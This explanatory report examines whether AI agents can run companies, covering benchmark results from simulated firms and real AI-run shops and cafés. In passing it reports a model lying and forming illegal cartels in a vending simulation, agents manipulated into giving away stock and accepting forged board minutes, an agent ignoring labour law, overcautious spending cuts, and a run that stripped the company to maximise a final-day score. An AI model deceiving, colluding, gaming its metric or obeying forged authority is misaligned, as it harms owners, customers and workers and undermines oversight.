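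Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and a drug company run by AI would have to wait for them just as its competitors do. If most industries have delays like this, the cautious firms in the market example would hold a share closer to 43% than 20% after 30 years. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, for instance by making drug testing faster, and to prepare society to withstand failures, since making models safe is only part of the defence.

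They also think AI's results on open-ended work are falling further behind its results on checkable tasks, a gap that also appeared in METR's tests. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is another reason to expect the handover to take longer, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once agents improve.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual scenario, so slow change doesn't refute it. Start-ups that use agents from the first day have no old organisation to redesign, and they could take customers from firms that do. The two groups disagree mainly about institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions can use the extra time well, while Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run businesses to be weakening them in the meantime.

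Anthropic's conduct suggests that competition leaves AI companies room for some restraint. Its policy no longer promises to keep risks low regardless of what other developers do, on the grounds that if careful companies pause, the least careful will set the pace. Yet it has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But he also asked for laws to control the pace, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary delays to be enough.

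### What refusing would cost

Keeping people in charge can also do harm. If an agent would run a chain of clinics better than its present managers, refusing to put it in charge means longer waits or worse care for patients. A village shop may close because its owner retires and nobody wants to take over. Human bosses also commit fraud and lobby against the public interest, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kapoor and colleagues object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

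Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI would often sacrifice value, and argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder firms will try to get round it. They also warn that if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least say. They therefore regard limits mainly as a way to gain time.

Whether it is worth giving up the benefits of AI-run organisations depends largely on the probability of catastrophe. If handing organisations to AI added a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year, and very few business benefits could justify it. At one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths a year, and better-run clinics alone could easily save more lives than that. Nobody can derive the probability from data, and the two sides' estimates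 probably differ by more than a factor of a thousand.

The risk also depends on the organisation. One AI-run café adds almost nothing to it, so a ban that covered the café would be hard to defend. In an army or an AI company, a mistake might be impossible to undo. People who would delegate tend to assume that owners can take a firm back if the agent turns out badly, while people who would refuse assume that by then it will be too late. The owner of a single firm can check this by having people run the business without the agent for a week every few months. If they no longer can, the agent has become hard to remove, whatever its aims.

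## Can AI agents run a simulated company?

Researchers can put different models in charge of the same simulated company without risking real money. Simulators are therefore the easiest place to check whether better models and software are enough to run an organisation. The results so far are mixed. In CEO-Bench, a Princeton test built by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, most models lose the company's money, and two of the strongest models have earned less than a fixed set of rules. In a test from September 2026, three models beat such rules.

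### The company in CEO-Bench

The simulated company, NovaMind, sells software by subscription. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent runs it for 500 days unless cash falls below zero, which ends the simulation. Chen and colleagues give the agent 34 tools, which it can use to set prices, buy advertising, fund development and customer support, rent computing capacity, pay for market research, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. A database of 19 tables holds the company's accounts, subscriptions and support tickets. The agent works by writing short programs, so it can, for example, look up every customer who pays more than $79 and offer each a different discount in one step.

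The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Within a group, each customer has a budget and a minimum quality that they will accept at each price. A customer takes a plan at price *C* if

*Q* ≥ *Q*_req(*C*)

where *Q* is the quality the customer experiences and *Q*_req(*C*) is the quality they require at that price. Outages, unanswered complaints, advertisements inside the product and a stingy usage allowance all reduce *Q*. The agent never sees either number.

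A customer's satisfaction on day *t* is a running average of the gap between the two:

*S*ₜ = *λS*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)(*Q* − *Q*_req)

The constant *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly customers forget. If it were 0.9, nearly half the effect of one bad day would remain a week later. Customers reconsider their subscriptions only on billing days, about once a month. An agent that cuts the support budget therefore saves money at once and may lose customers weeks later. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, which slows the arrival of new customers, including those from related groups that had no complaint.

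Rivals improve their products from time to time, which raises the quality that customers expect. The size of the rise depends partly on how much the agent has improved its own product. In the standard setting, rivals can match 20% to 50% of the agent's general improvements, so if it has added 10 points of quality, their next move might raise expectations by 2 to 5 points. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy. Customers' tastes also drift, and demand follows an economic cycle that the agent learns about late. The agent's history is wiped every week, so when sales fall, it has to work out why from the database and its own notes.

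### Best runs and bankruptcies

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. In their July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, but another went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million once and went bankrupt twice. The rule-based baseline ended with $15.8 million.

| Manager | Results | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
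| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | earlier | $27.8 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | earlier | $21.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | earlier | $0.39 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | earlier | $0.07 million | 2 of 3 |
| Rule-based baseline | both | $15.8 million | one fixed policy |

Scoring a manager by its best run makes it look better than it is, because a real owner gets only one run. If a bankrupt company counts as zero, Sol's three runs average about $3.8 million, which is still a good return on $1 million. But an owner who hired Sol on this record should expect to lose everything two times out of three. Weaker models did much worse. Grok 4.20, for example, lasted 28 days on average.

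Fable 5's best run also shows that early results can be misleading. By day 30, the agent's heavy spending on advertising, development and computing capacity had used up more than a third of the company's money, leaving about $626,000. An owner checking the accounts that day might reasonably have dismissed the agent, but it went on to make $12.6 million.

The results changed a lot between versions. The Decoder reported earlier figures in which Fable 5's best run reached $47.15 million, nearly four times the July figure. One of Fable 5's three runs in those earlier figures stopped because the model refused to continue, and in the other two the system passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so the result didn't really measure a single model. Three models beat the baseline in the earlier figures, but neither Fable 5 nor Sol does in the July figures, even though the baseline's score stayed the same.

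Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world, so the scores support only rough conclusions. It is fairly safe to conclude that strong models sometimes build a profitable company in this simulator and that most models don't, but the scores don't reliably show which of the leading models is the best manager. They also don't show that people would do better, because Chen and colleagues compared the models with a fixed policy, not with human managers.

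### The fixed policy that earned $15.8 million

The baseline follows a few simple rules. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and never changes the prices. It sells to one customer group, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, and from day 20 spends $750 a day on advertising to it. It also spends $200 a day on general development. Once a week it adjusts computing capacity to recent use. If cash drops to $100,000, it stops the optional spending. It does no market research, ignores rivals and doesn't negotiate with anyone.

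That adds up to $6,950 a day before computing and support, so without revenue the starting cash would run out in under five months. The policy works because the company gains and keeps enough customers before then.

The comparison isn't like for like, so it doesn't show that a few lines of code manage a company better than the best AI. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the policy, with different prices, target groups, spending and levels of cash at which spending stops. They ran each for the full 500 days in the same simulated world that the models faced, and kept the best. The policy also puts its advertising money into the most effective channel for its customers, which it looks up in a table inside the simulator. The agents can't see that table, so they have to find the channel by spending money on less effective ones.

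The baseline doesn't show that rules can replace judgement in a new market. A human manager would probably also get excellent results with 24 attempts at the same 500 days and a list of which advertisements work. People used judgement to choose which 24 policies to try, then used the simulator's results to find the best one.

Chen and colleagues designed the simulator to require constant adaptation, yet the baseline policy, which hardly adapts, makes more money than most agents that try to. Choosing one group of customers and investing in it steadily is a good strategy in the simulator, and every agent could have used it. Some agents presumably failed by changing course too often or spreading money too thinly, although the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these mistakes.

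At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues estimate that the company could earn up to about $2.2 billion. They assume that it serves all 26 groups at the highest prices each will accept and keeps nearly every customer, then cut the result roughly in half to allow for friction. The company would have to spend more than $2 billion after starting with $1 million, and the estimate ignores whether cash would arrive in time to cover that spending. It shows that the company could earn far more than $12.6 million, but no one has shown how to do so.

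### What the profitable agents did

Chen and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the leaders in the ten-model version of their results, with the other models to find out what separated good runs from bad ones. The clearest difference was in development spending. The two leaders put almost 90% of it into improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 43% for the rest. This suits a market where rivals quickly copy general improvements.

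The leading models also learned more from their own records. Choosing among the five advertising channels at random would put 20% of the money into the best one for each customer group. Most models did worse, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did better. On day 133, GPT-5.5 compared the prices in deals it had won and lost with large customers. In one group, 403 customers had walked away from offers averaging about $40 for the middle plan, which strongly suggests that the price was too high or the product not good enough.

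Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulator. On day 77, with about $1.27 million in the bank, it grouped its subscribers by the week they had joined, estimated how many would renew, and projected its cash 1, 4, 12 and 26 weeks ahead under assumptions ranging from disastrous to optimistic. Nobody made this calculation before the price rise at the subscription firm. It shows which assumptions about customers would bankrupt the company, although it doesn't reveal how customers will behave.

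Opus 4.7, by contrast, cut spending after each setback. Its company therefore survived all 500 days in every run, but the cuts gave it no way to earn money, and even its best run ended with less than half the money it started with.

Two of the other measures are weaker. Chen and colleagues took the word "if" in an agent's notes as a sign of planning, and judged how quickly the agent adapted by when the word "competitor" first appeared after a rival's move. The stronger models did better on both, but some models word their notes more carefully than others. Only two of the ten models made money, so it is also hard to tell whether any of these habits causes success or just tends to come with a better model.

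### Changing the harness, the rival and the deadline

The software around the model had a large effect. Most runs used Chen and colleagues' own plain harness. When they instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and Sol in Codex, coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, both agents took fewer steps per simulated day and made less money. Earlier runs of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex had the same result. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' standing instructions, written for software engineering, caused this, though they can't see everything the tools do.

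The same model became a better or worse manager without any retraining, which supports the view that better engineering will fix such failures. It also means that each score in these tests measures a model and its harness together. A leading model installed in a company's existing software may manage much worse than it did in the benchmark.

The researchers then weakened the rivals, which made the company considerably easier to run. Removing the rivals entirely made it much easier still. So a good part of the difficulty comes from a market that keeps changing.

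Shortening the test to 50 days helped less than one might expect. Of the models in this trial, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, even though the agents knew the new deadline. Losing track of a long project therefore can't fully explain the poor results. A 50-day deadline does call for a different strategy, because advertising and development that would pay off in the third month waste money. An agent that invests for the long term will do badly, while one that spends almost nothing will lose little.

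### Eight firms in one market

CEO-Bench simulates rival firms with a formula. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead puts eight firms into one market, each with its own manager. Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and $16,000 of stock, and sells three grades of product to three kinds of customer for 500 days. Every week the managers set prices, order stock, divide their advertising budgets and decide whether to invest in research or capacity. They can't see each other's accounts or message each other. As in CEO-Bench, they carry over only their own notes from week to week.

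The score is the firm's final cash plus what its remaining stock would sell for, minus the $516,000 it started with. The nine managers were eight language models and a rule-based baseline, which Yan and colleagues had chosen in a separate search of 75 simulated worlds.

To find out what difference a manager makes, the study ran the market with all eight models, then replaced each model in turn with the rule, keeping the other seven. Each of the nine line-ups ran in three worlds with different random events, which made 27 markets and 24 results per manager. The other firms could react to the replacement, as they would in a real market.

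| Manager | Average score | Own firm, compared with the rule | Seven rivals together | All eight firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | +$23,000 | +$134,000 | +$157,000 |
| Rule | −$47,000 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | +$14,000 | −$98,000 | −$84,000 |
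| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | −$53,000 | +$109,000 | +$56,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | −$327,000 | −$131,000 | −$458,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | −$460,000 | −$180,000 | −$640,000 |

Astra, Sol and Qwen finished ahead of the rule on average, and the other five models finished behind it. Astra gained about 23% of the firm's starting value over 500 days and Sol gained about 19%. Neither went bankrupt. Qwen's lead is less certain, because when Yan and colleagues repeated one of the worlds twice, its average went from a loss to a gain and then to a larger loss, which put it just below the rule.

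The study also ran the same simulation with a manager that made no decisions and left the firm's opening policies in place. Six of the models did better than this idle manager, but Sonnet 5 and Doubao did worse, so their decisions on balance cost their firms money.

Astra is newer than any model in the July CEO-Bench results, so its success here is some evidence that AI managers improve as models do. The evidence would be stronger if Astra had clearly beaten Sol, but in the matched comparison with the rule, Sol gained slightly more for its own firm than Astra did for its.

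### How Sol gained while the market lost

Putting Sol in charge instead of the rule made its firm $132,000 better off and its seven rivals $221,000 worse off, or about $32,000 each. The eight firms together lost $90,000. The reason lies partly in how customers choose. In the simulator, the chance that a customer picks a given product is roughly

*P* = *e*^*v* ÷ (*e*^*v*₀ + sum of *e*^*v* over all products on offer)

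where *v* is the product's appeal and *v*₀ is the appeal of buying nothing. Suppose eight firms each sell one product and all nine choices are equally attractive, so that each has a ninth of the customers. One firm then advertises and makes its product more appealing. Its new customers come equally from the other eight choices, seven of which are rivals. Only one in eight of its extra sales comes from people who wouldn't have bought anything.

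The advertising costs money, and the rivals still have to pay for stock and capacity they ordered for customers they have since lost. In the simulated firms' accounts, Sol spent more than Astra on marketing and capacity and won more consumer orders. Its rivals cut their spending in response, but by less than they lost in revenue. With Astra in the same market, the rivals cut spending by more than they lost in revenue, so they ended up better off. Astra kept trimming stock and unused capacity.

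Yan and colleagues present this explanation as likely but unproven. Sol's effect on the market was negative in two of the three worlds and positive in the third. Its effect on any particular rival is even less certain, because only four of the 56 pairs of models had an average effect larger than its ordinary variation between runs. Despite Astra's good influence, the firms in the eight-model markets still lost money as a group, though less than they would have with the rule.

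"The market" here means the firms' combined profits. The score leaves out customers, who may well have gained if Sol's presence brought them better offers. An owner would be happy with Sol, but a government deciding whether agents should run most of the firms in an industry would also want to know the effects on the other seven owners and the customers. Testing one company at a time doesn't measure those effects.

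### Vending machines and an earlier start-up

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a narrower test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates prices, orders stock and decides what to charge. The agent's score is its average balance over five runs.

Fable 5 ended with about $5,700, according to Chen and colleagues. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, so Fable 5 made less than a tenth of that. Someone who knows which suppliers and products the simulator contains can make such an estimate more easily. Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* quotes Andon Labs as saying that Claude Opus 5 made more money in the simulation than any other model it had tested, although the model also lied and formed illegal cartels.

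Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's money grows fairly steadily in Vending-Bench 2 once it has found decent suppliers, because it can keep restocking what sells. In their own simulator, an agent may have to lose money for a month or more before it starts to profit. They also object that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, so an agent can sometimes get a better price with a promise that no real supplier would believe. The customers in their simulator follow written formulas and can't be persuaded. But real suppliers bargain, so a simulator without negotiation leaves out a skill that shopkeepers need.

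YC-Bench, which He, Jain and colleagues released in April 2026, was an earlier step from running a vending machine towards running a whole company. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000, choosing which clients' work to accept and keeping notes on its staff. Some clients try to cheat it. besthub.dev's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* reports that five of twelve models avoided a loss, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did best with an average of $1.27 million. The successful agents used a simple method to avoid being cheated by the same clients again: they wrote down which clients had cheated them and checked the list before taking new orders.

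### Settling arguments between executives

The agent is the only manager in each of these companies, so nobody argues with it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model handles conflicting advice, as a chief executive must. The model has to move money between a company's divisions after hearing from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each have different information. The finance chief may know that a loan is about to become harder to renew, while the marketing chief sees an opportunity that will soon close.

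The model must produce a plan that specifies which divisions give up money, which receive it and how much, and explain how it weighed the advice. A program then scores the plan on four criteria: whether it stays within the limits on transfers, takes account of all the advisers, is as bold as the company's situation warrants, and reflects earlier decisions. Most scenarios have several acceptable answers.

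All five models were good at obeying the limits and worst at judging how bold to be. Google's Gemma-4-27B had the best overall score, about 74 out of 100. Dai and colleagues describe three typical failures. A model may adopt one adviser's plan, for example by refusing every investment because the finance chief is worried. It may fall back on a small, safe change when the evidence is unclear. Or it may ignore history and keep sending money to a division that already has more than it can use.

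They also report that models which engage more with the conflicting views tend to act less decisively. Committees of people have the same problem. This isn't obvious from the average scores, because the two models that scored highest for weighing advice also scored highest for boldness. But the boldness score rewards a change of the right size, not a large one, so both findings can be true.

This small study tested small or old models once on each of 13 scenarios. Nemotron-9B came last overall but scored about 86 on the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts, where Gemma scored 64, which suggests that the scores depend a lot on chance. The test also involved no real argument, because a single model received the advisers' positions in writing and worked through them in one pass. No adviser withheld a figure or threatened to resign. A program marked the plans against acceptable ranges, so the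 scores measure agreement with the people who set those ranges. The test does show that a model can produce a valid budget and still misjudge how much to change.

Dai and colleagues' test is also called CEO-Bench, like the Princeton simulator, and two more tests share the name. Weichsel (2026), in *Introducing CEO Bench*, presents one from the company Turing, in which agents do finance and operations work using more than 1,100 files from an invented mattress-and-sleep brand. This is closer to doing assigned work than to directing a company. dave.engineer's CEO Bench, which began partly as a joke about replacing bosses, grades written answers to questions about leadership. A model reported to have come top in CEO-Bench may therefore have built a profitable simulated company, divided a budget, done finance and operations work, or written good answers about leadership.

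### What the simulators leave out

Success in all the simulated companies is a sum of money on a known final day, which leaves out the owner's purpose. In its best run, Opus 4.8 decided to stop investing, cut expenses and live off what it had earned, and it had no customers left partway through the 500 days. Its $27.8 million in the bank counts as a better result than GPT-5.5's $21.3 million, although GPT-5.5 still had a company with paying customers. A buyer might well have offered more than the difference for that company. In CEO Arena, unfinished research, spare capacity and customers' goodwill are also worth nothing on the last day, so a clever manager runs them down, even though a family that wants to pass on its business would want to keep them.

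Much of the law is also missing. Chen and colleagues leave out compliance, security and raising money from investors, and Yan and colleagues leave out regulation, finance and the labour market. An agent in CEO-Bench can raise a price without notice and not break consumer law, and it never has to answer to a court. But some of these omissions make the job harder. NovaMind closes on the first day its cash goes below zero. A real start-up with loyal customers and an empty bank account might get a loan, so it might have survived some of the bankruptcies.

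An agent could do very well in all these tests without being good at dealing with people, which was much of the job for the executives Mintzberg followed. The simulated customers compare quality with price, regardless of who is in charge, and no bank asks for a personal guarantee. There are no employees who need winning over or who might keep bad news from the boss. Customer support is a daily budget that settles complaints at a rate set by a formula, so an agent can double that budget without hiring anyone.

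The simulation also leaves out product ideas. Chen and colleagues represent the whole product by a quality score, because they found no reliable way to judge a proposal for a different kind of product. The agent can improve the software for a group of customers, but it can't propose an add-on for accountants. The agent's scores in the simulation are therefore not evidence for or against the view that AI can produce a new theory of a business.

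Finally, a simulator can only produce events that its designers allowed for. The agent doesn't know how often rivals will improve their products or by how much, but the program contains the odds, and enough attempts would reveal them. In Knight's terms, this is mostly risk that the agent hasn't yet measured. NovaMind's rivals raise the quality that customers expect, but they never start giving the product away. The designers could add a price war, a bank failure or a new tax, and agents that coped with those would deserve more trust, though they would still face only the surprises that the designers had thought of.

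## What happened when AI agents ran real shops, cafés and start-ups

Real customers do things that no simulator designer would have planned for. In 2025 Anthropic put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. An employee asked, half-jokingly, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. Others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent was soon selling them for less than it had paid. Since then agents have also run a gift shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and a software start-up. They handled a lot of routine work competently, including hiring, but the office shop is the only one of the four businesses reported to have had mostly profitable weeks.

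### The office shop before and after its repairs

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month. An agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, restocked it for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

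Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful goods, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. A discount that size loses money on any item marked up by less than a third, so an item bought for $10 and priced at $13 would sell for $9.75. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

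Anthropic said it wouldn't hire Claudius, but it thought most of the failures had clear remedies, such as stronger instructions, better search tools and a system for tracking customers. The company named these remedies before trying them, so the second phase is a reasonable test of whether tools fix such failures.

According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model. Claudius got a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its stock list now showed what it had paid for each item. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

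Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Before replying to a request for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but it helped much less. Cash set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant giving up the whole price of a sale. Cash refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

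Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they tended to miss the same things. If two reviewers each overlook one bad deal in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten still does when they overlook the same deals. An owner who wants a check on an agent should therefore probably use a different model, or a plain rule such as a minimum price.

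For example, both agents missed a legal problem when an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions in January. Cash's version covered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The employee would buy the onions himself, and whichever side had gained from the price movement would pay the other the difference. Both agents liked the idea. Then another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958 that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. More capable models may well know this law, but here a person caught the problem, and only because they happened to be reading the conversation.

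### Why nobody can say which repair worked

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months and says there was no clean boundary between the two phases. Sonnet 4.5 might have done better than Sonnet 3.7 with the old tools, and Sonnet 3.7 might have done better with a list of costs. The goods changed as well. A third agent, Clothius, took over branded clothing and other custom items, many of which sold at a decent profit. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, which was much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and could do the lettering itself.

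The customers' behaviour also changed. In the first phase, Anthropic's employees enjoyed talking Claudius into discounts. After some months they began to tire of it, which Anthropic gives as one reason unwise discounts became less of a problem. That change would have helped the shop's earnings even if Claudius had learned nothing.

To separate the effects of changing the model, tools and procedures, Anthropic would have had to test all eight combinations of old and new, such as the old model with the new tools and old procedures. Four machines could have covered these in two rounds, though machines in London and New York have different customers.

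Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try both set-ups in their newsroom, and they were even less forgiving than Anthropic's staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Joanna Stern wrote in the Journal that adding the chief executive didn't save the business, because a colleague forged board minutes suspending its authority and the agents accepted them. So the repairs worked with customers who mostly wanted snacks, but not with people determined to get things for free, and a public shop has to expect a few such people.

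The second phase still gives the engineering view some support. Claudius often sold below cost in the first phase, and did so much less once it could see its costs. But these fixes mostly gave Claudius facts it had lacked. Anthropic, not Claudius, made the largest strategic decisions, which were to open in other cities, hire a chief executive and split off the clothing business. Even the profitable shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent can direct a firm. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the profits cover the cost of running the models, which mattered a great deal in the next two businesses.

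### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Market, a San Francisco store, opened on an expensive shopping street on April 10, 2026. Andon Labs' founders had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and given a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told Luna to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Luna then found painters and contractors, advertised for shop workers, interviewed them and wrote a staff handbook that impressed the founders.

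Its memory impressed them less. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and it kept buying candles. Within two weeks of opening, it had muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop had to close for three days. A human manager might also have bought the candles, but would almost certainly have noticed that nobody was scheduled to open the shop.

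Luna was a lenient boss. etailment (2026), a German retail news site drawing on reports in t3n and Spiegel, says that Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals and was generous with time off. But Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched out for it. In August Luna did dismiss a worker for being late, leaving their post and charging snacks to the shop's card. Luna's leniency may have lost the shop some sales when the counter was unstaffed, but probably not many, because there were so few customers.

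Slashdot quotes one shop worker as telling IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. The AI, Luna, repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. When it sent him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. He still called it a decent manager. Ignoring bad instructions helped the shop, but it also makes Luna's own contribution harder to measure.

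### How much Andon Market has lost

Reports of the shop's finances differ. The New York Times reported in late April that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* gives $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent. Spending is not the same as a loss, because a shop still has the goods it hasn't sold, and its sales bring in money.

The best later figure comes from screens in the shop that show its sales and balance. In September an SFGate reporter found that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and etailment reports nearly the same balance after five months. etailment also reports that revenue and the bill Andon Labs owes Anthropic for the AI model were each about $20,000, but SFGate's reporter wrote that revenue was far behind the AI bill.

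A drop of $40,000 can't be the whole loss. If the $20,000 in sales went into the same account, Luna spent about $60,000 in five months. Rent for those months was $37,500, and two full-time workers at the reported wages of $24 and $22 an hour would cost about $40,000. Rent and wages together exceed $60,000, so Andon Labs must have paid some of them separately, unless the staff worked much shorter hours. Rent, full-time wages and the AI bill, minus sales, give a loss of nearly $78,000, before counting any stock.

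On the same assumptions, rent, wages and AI cost about $19,500 a month. If half the price of each item is profit, the shop would need monthly sales of $39,000 to break even, and it has been selling about $4,000. Even if the AI manager were free, the shop would need $31,000, nearly eight times its current sales. Better stock might have doubled or tripled sales, but any manager of a small gift shop would find it hard to raise them that much.

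Luna's forecast was more optimistic. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted that the store would turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The store did not turn a profit in that time.

People were also responsible for some of the poor sales. They left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost. Luna did set the prices, including $28 for a mug and $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. The shop's lead worker told a reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that "we're not pushing sales". According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs says that the shop isn't a commercial venture and that it wants to document how agents fail before other people deploy them without supervision.

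### The Stockholm café, from too much to too little

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge, initially running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mona arranged electricity and internet, applied for permits and opened accounts with wholesalers. When hiring baristas, it began by offering candidates interviews in person, which it could not conduct. It hired two, and sensibly turned down applicants with doctorates and engineering careers because they had too little experience with coffee.

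Mona, the AI running the café, had trouble ordering supplies. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that it placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees, and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

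Some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes her as saying that Mona forgot what it had ordered once the record of the order dropped out of that window. This explains the repeated orders well enough, but not the eggs, since Mona could have asked the staff what equipment the kitchen had.

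Associated Press (2026) reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its starting budget of a little over $21,000. Much of the budget went on setting up. If the takings went into the same account, Mona had spent about $22,000 in a few weeks.

Andon Labs later moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a second-hand account from a Vietnamese news site, says that by November Mona had stopped ordering fresh food, after noticing over the summer how many pastries went unsold. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps for a long time at room temperature. One barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some vowing not to return.

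An ordinary stocking calculation shows what is wrong with avoiding all waste. If a bun costs *c* and sells for *p*, and an unsold one goes in the bin, it pays to stock one more as long as

*P*(it sells) > *c* ÷ *p*

A bun that costs $1.50 and sells for $4 is worth stocking if the chance of selling it is above 37.5%. A café that buys ten a day and sells six throws away four but still earns $9 ($24 − $15). A café that buys none earns nothing on buns and also loses the coffee sales that would have come with them, so the true threshold is below 37.5%.

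Everyone could see Mona's mistake in spring because the 3,000 gloves took up so much space. The later mistake left few traces in the records. Accounts show the cost of discarded pastries but not the customers who walk out, and once the café stops selling pastries, it has no new sales figures that could show the decision was wrong. Firms in Neshenko and Ryall's model get stuck with inferior strategies in the same way. Mona could have discovered its mistake by ordering six buns for a week as a trial or by asking the baristas. Customers had a telephone for giving Mona feedback, but Kenh14 reports that it only repeated the opening hours.

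A café that has used up most of its budget has good reason to buy less, whatever model runs it, so the newer model was not necessarily too cautious, even if the older one was too free with money. Opus 4.7 did show something like excessive caution in Chen and colleagues' simulated company, where it cut spending after every setback and never found a way to earn. Kenh14's timing is also confusing, since it dates the end of fresh food to the summer but describes the new model as a preparation for winter.

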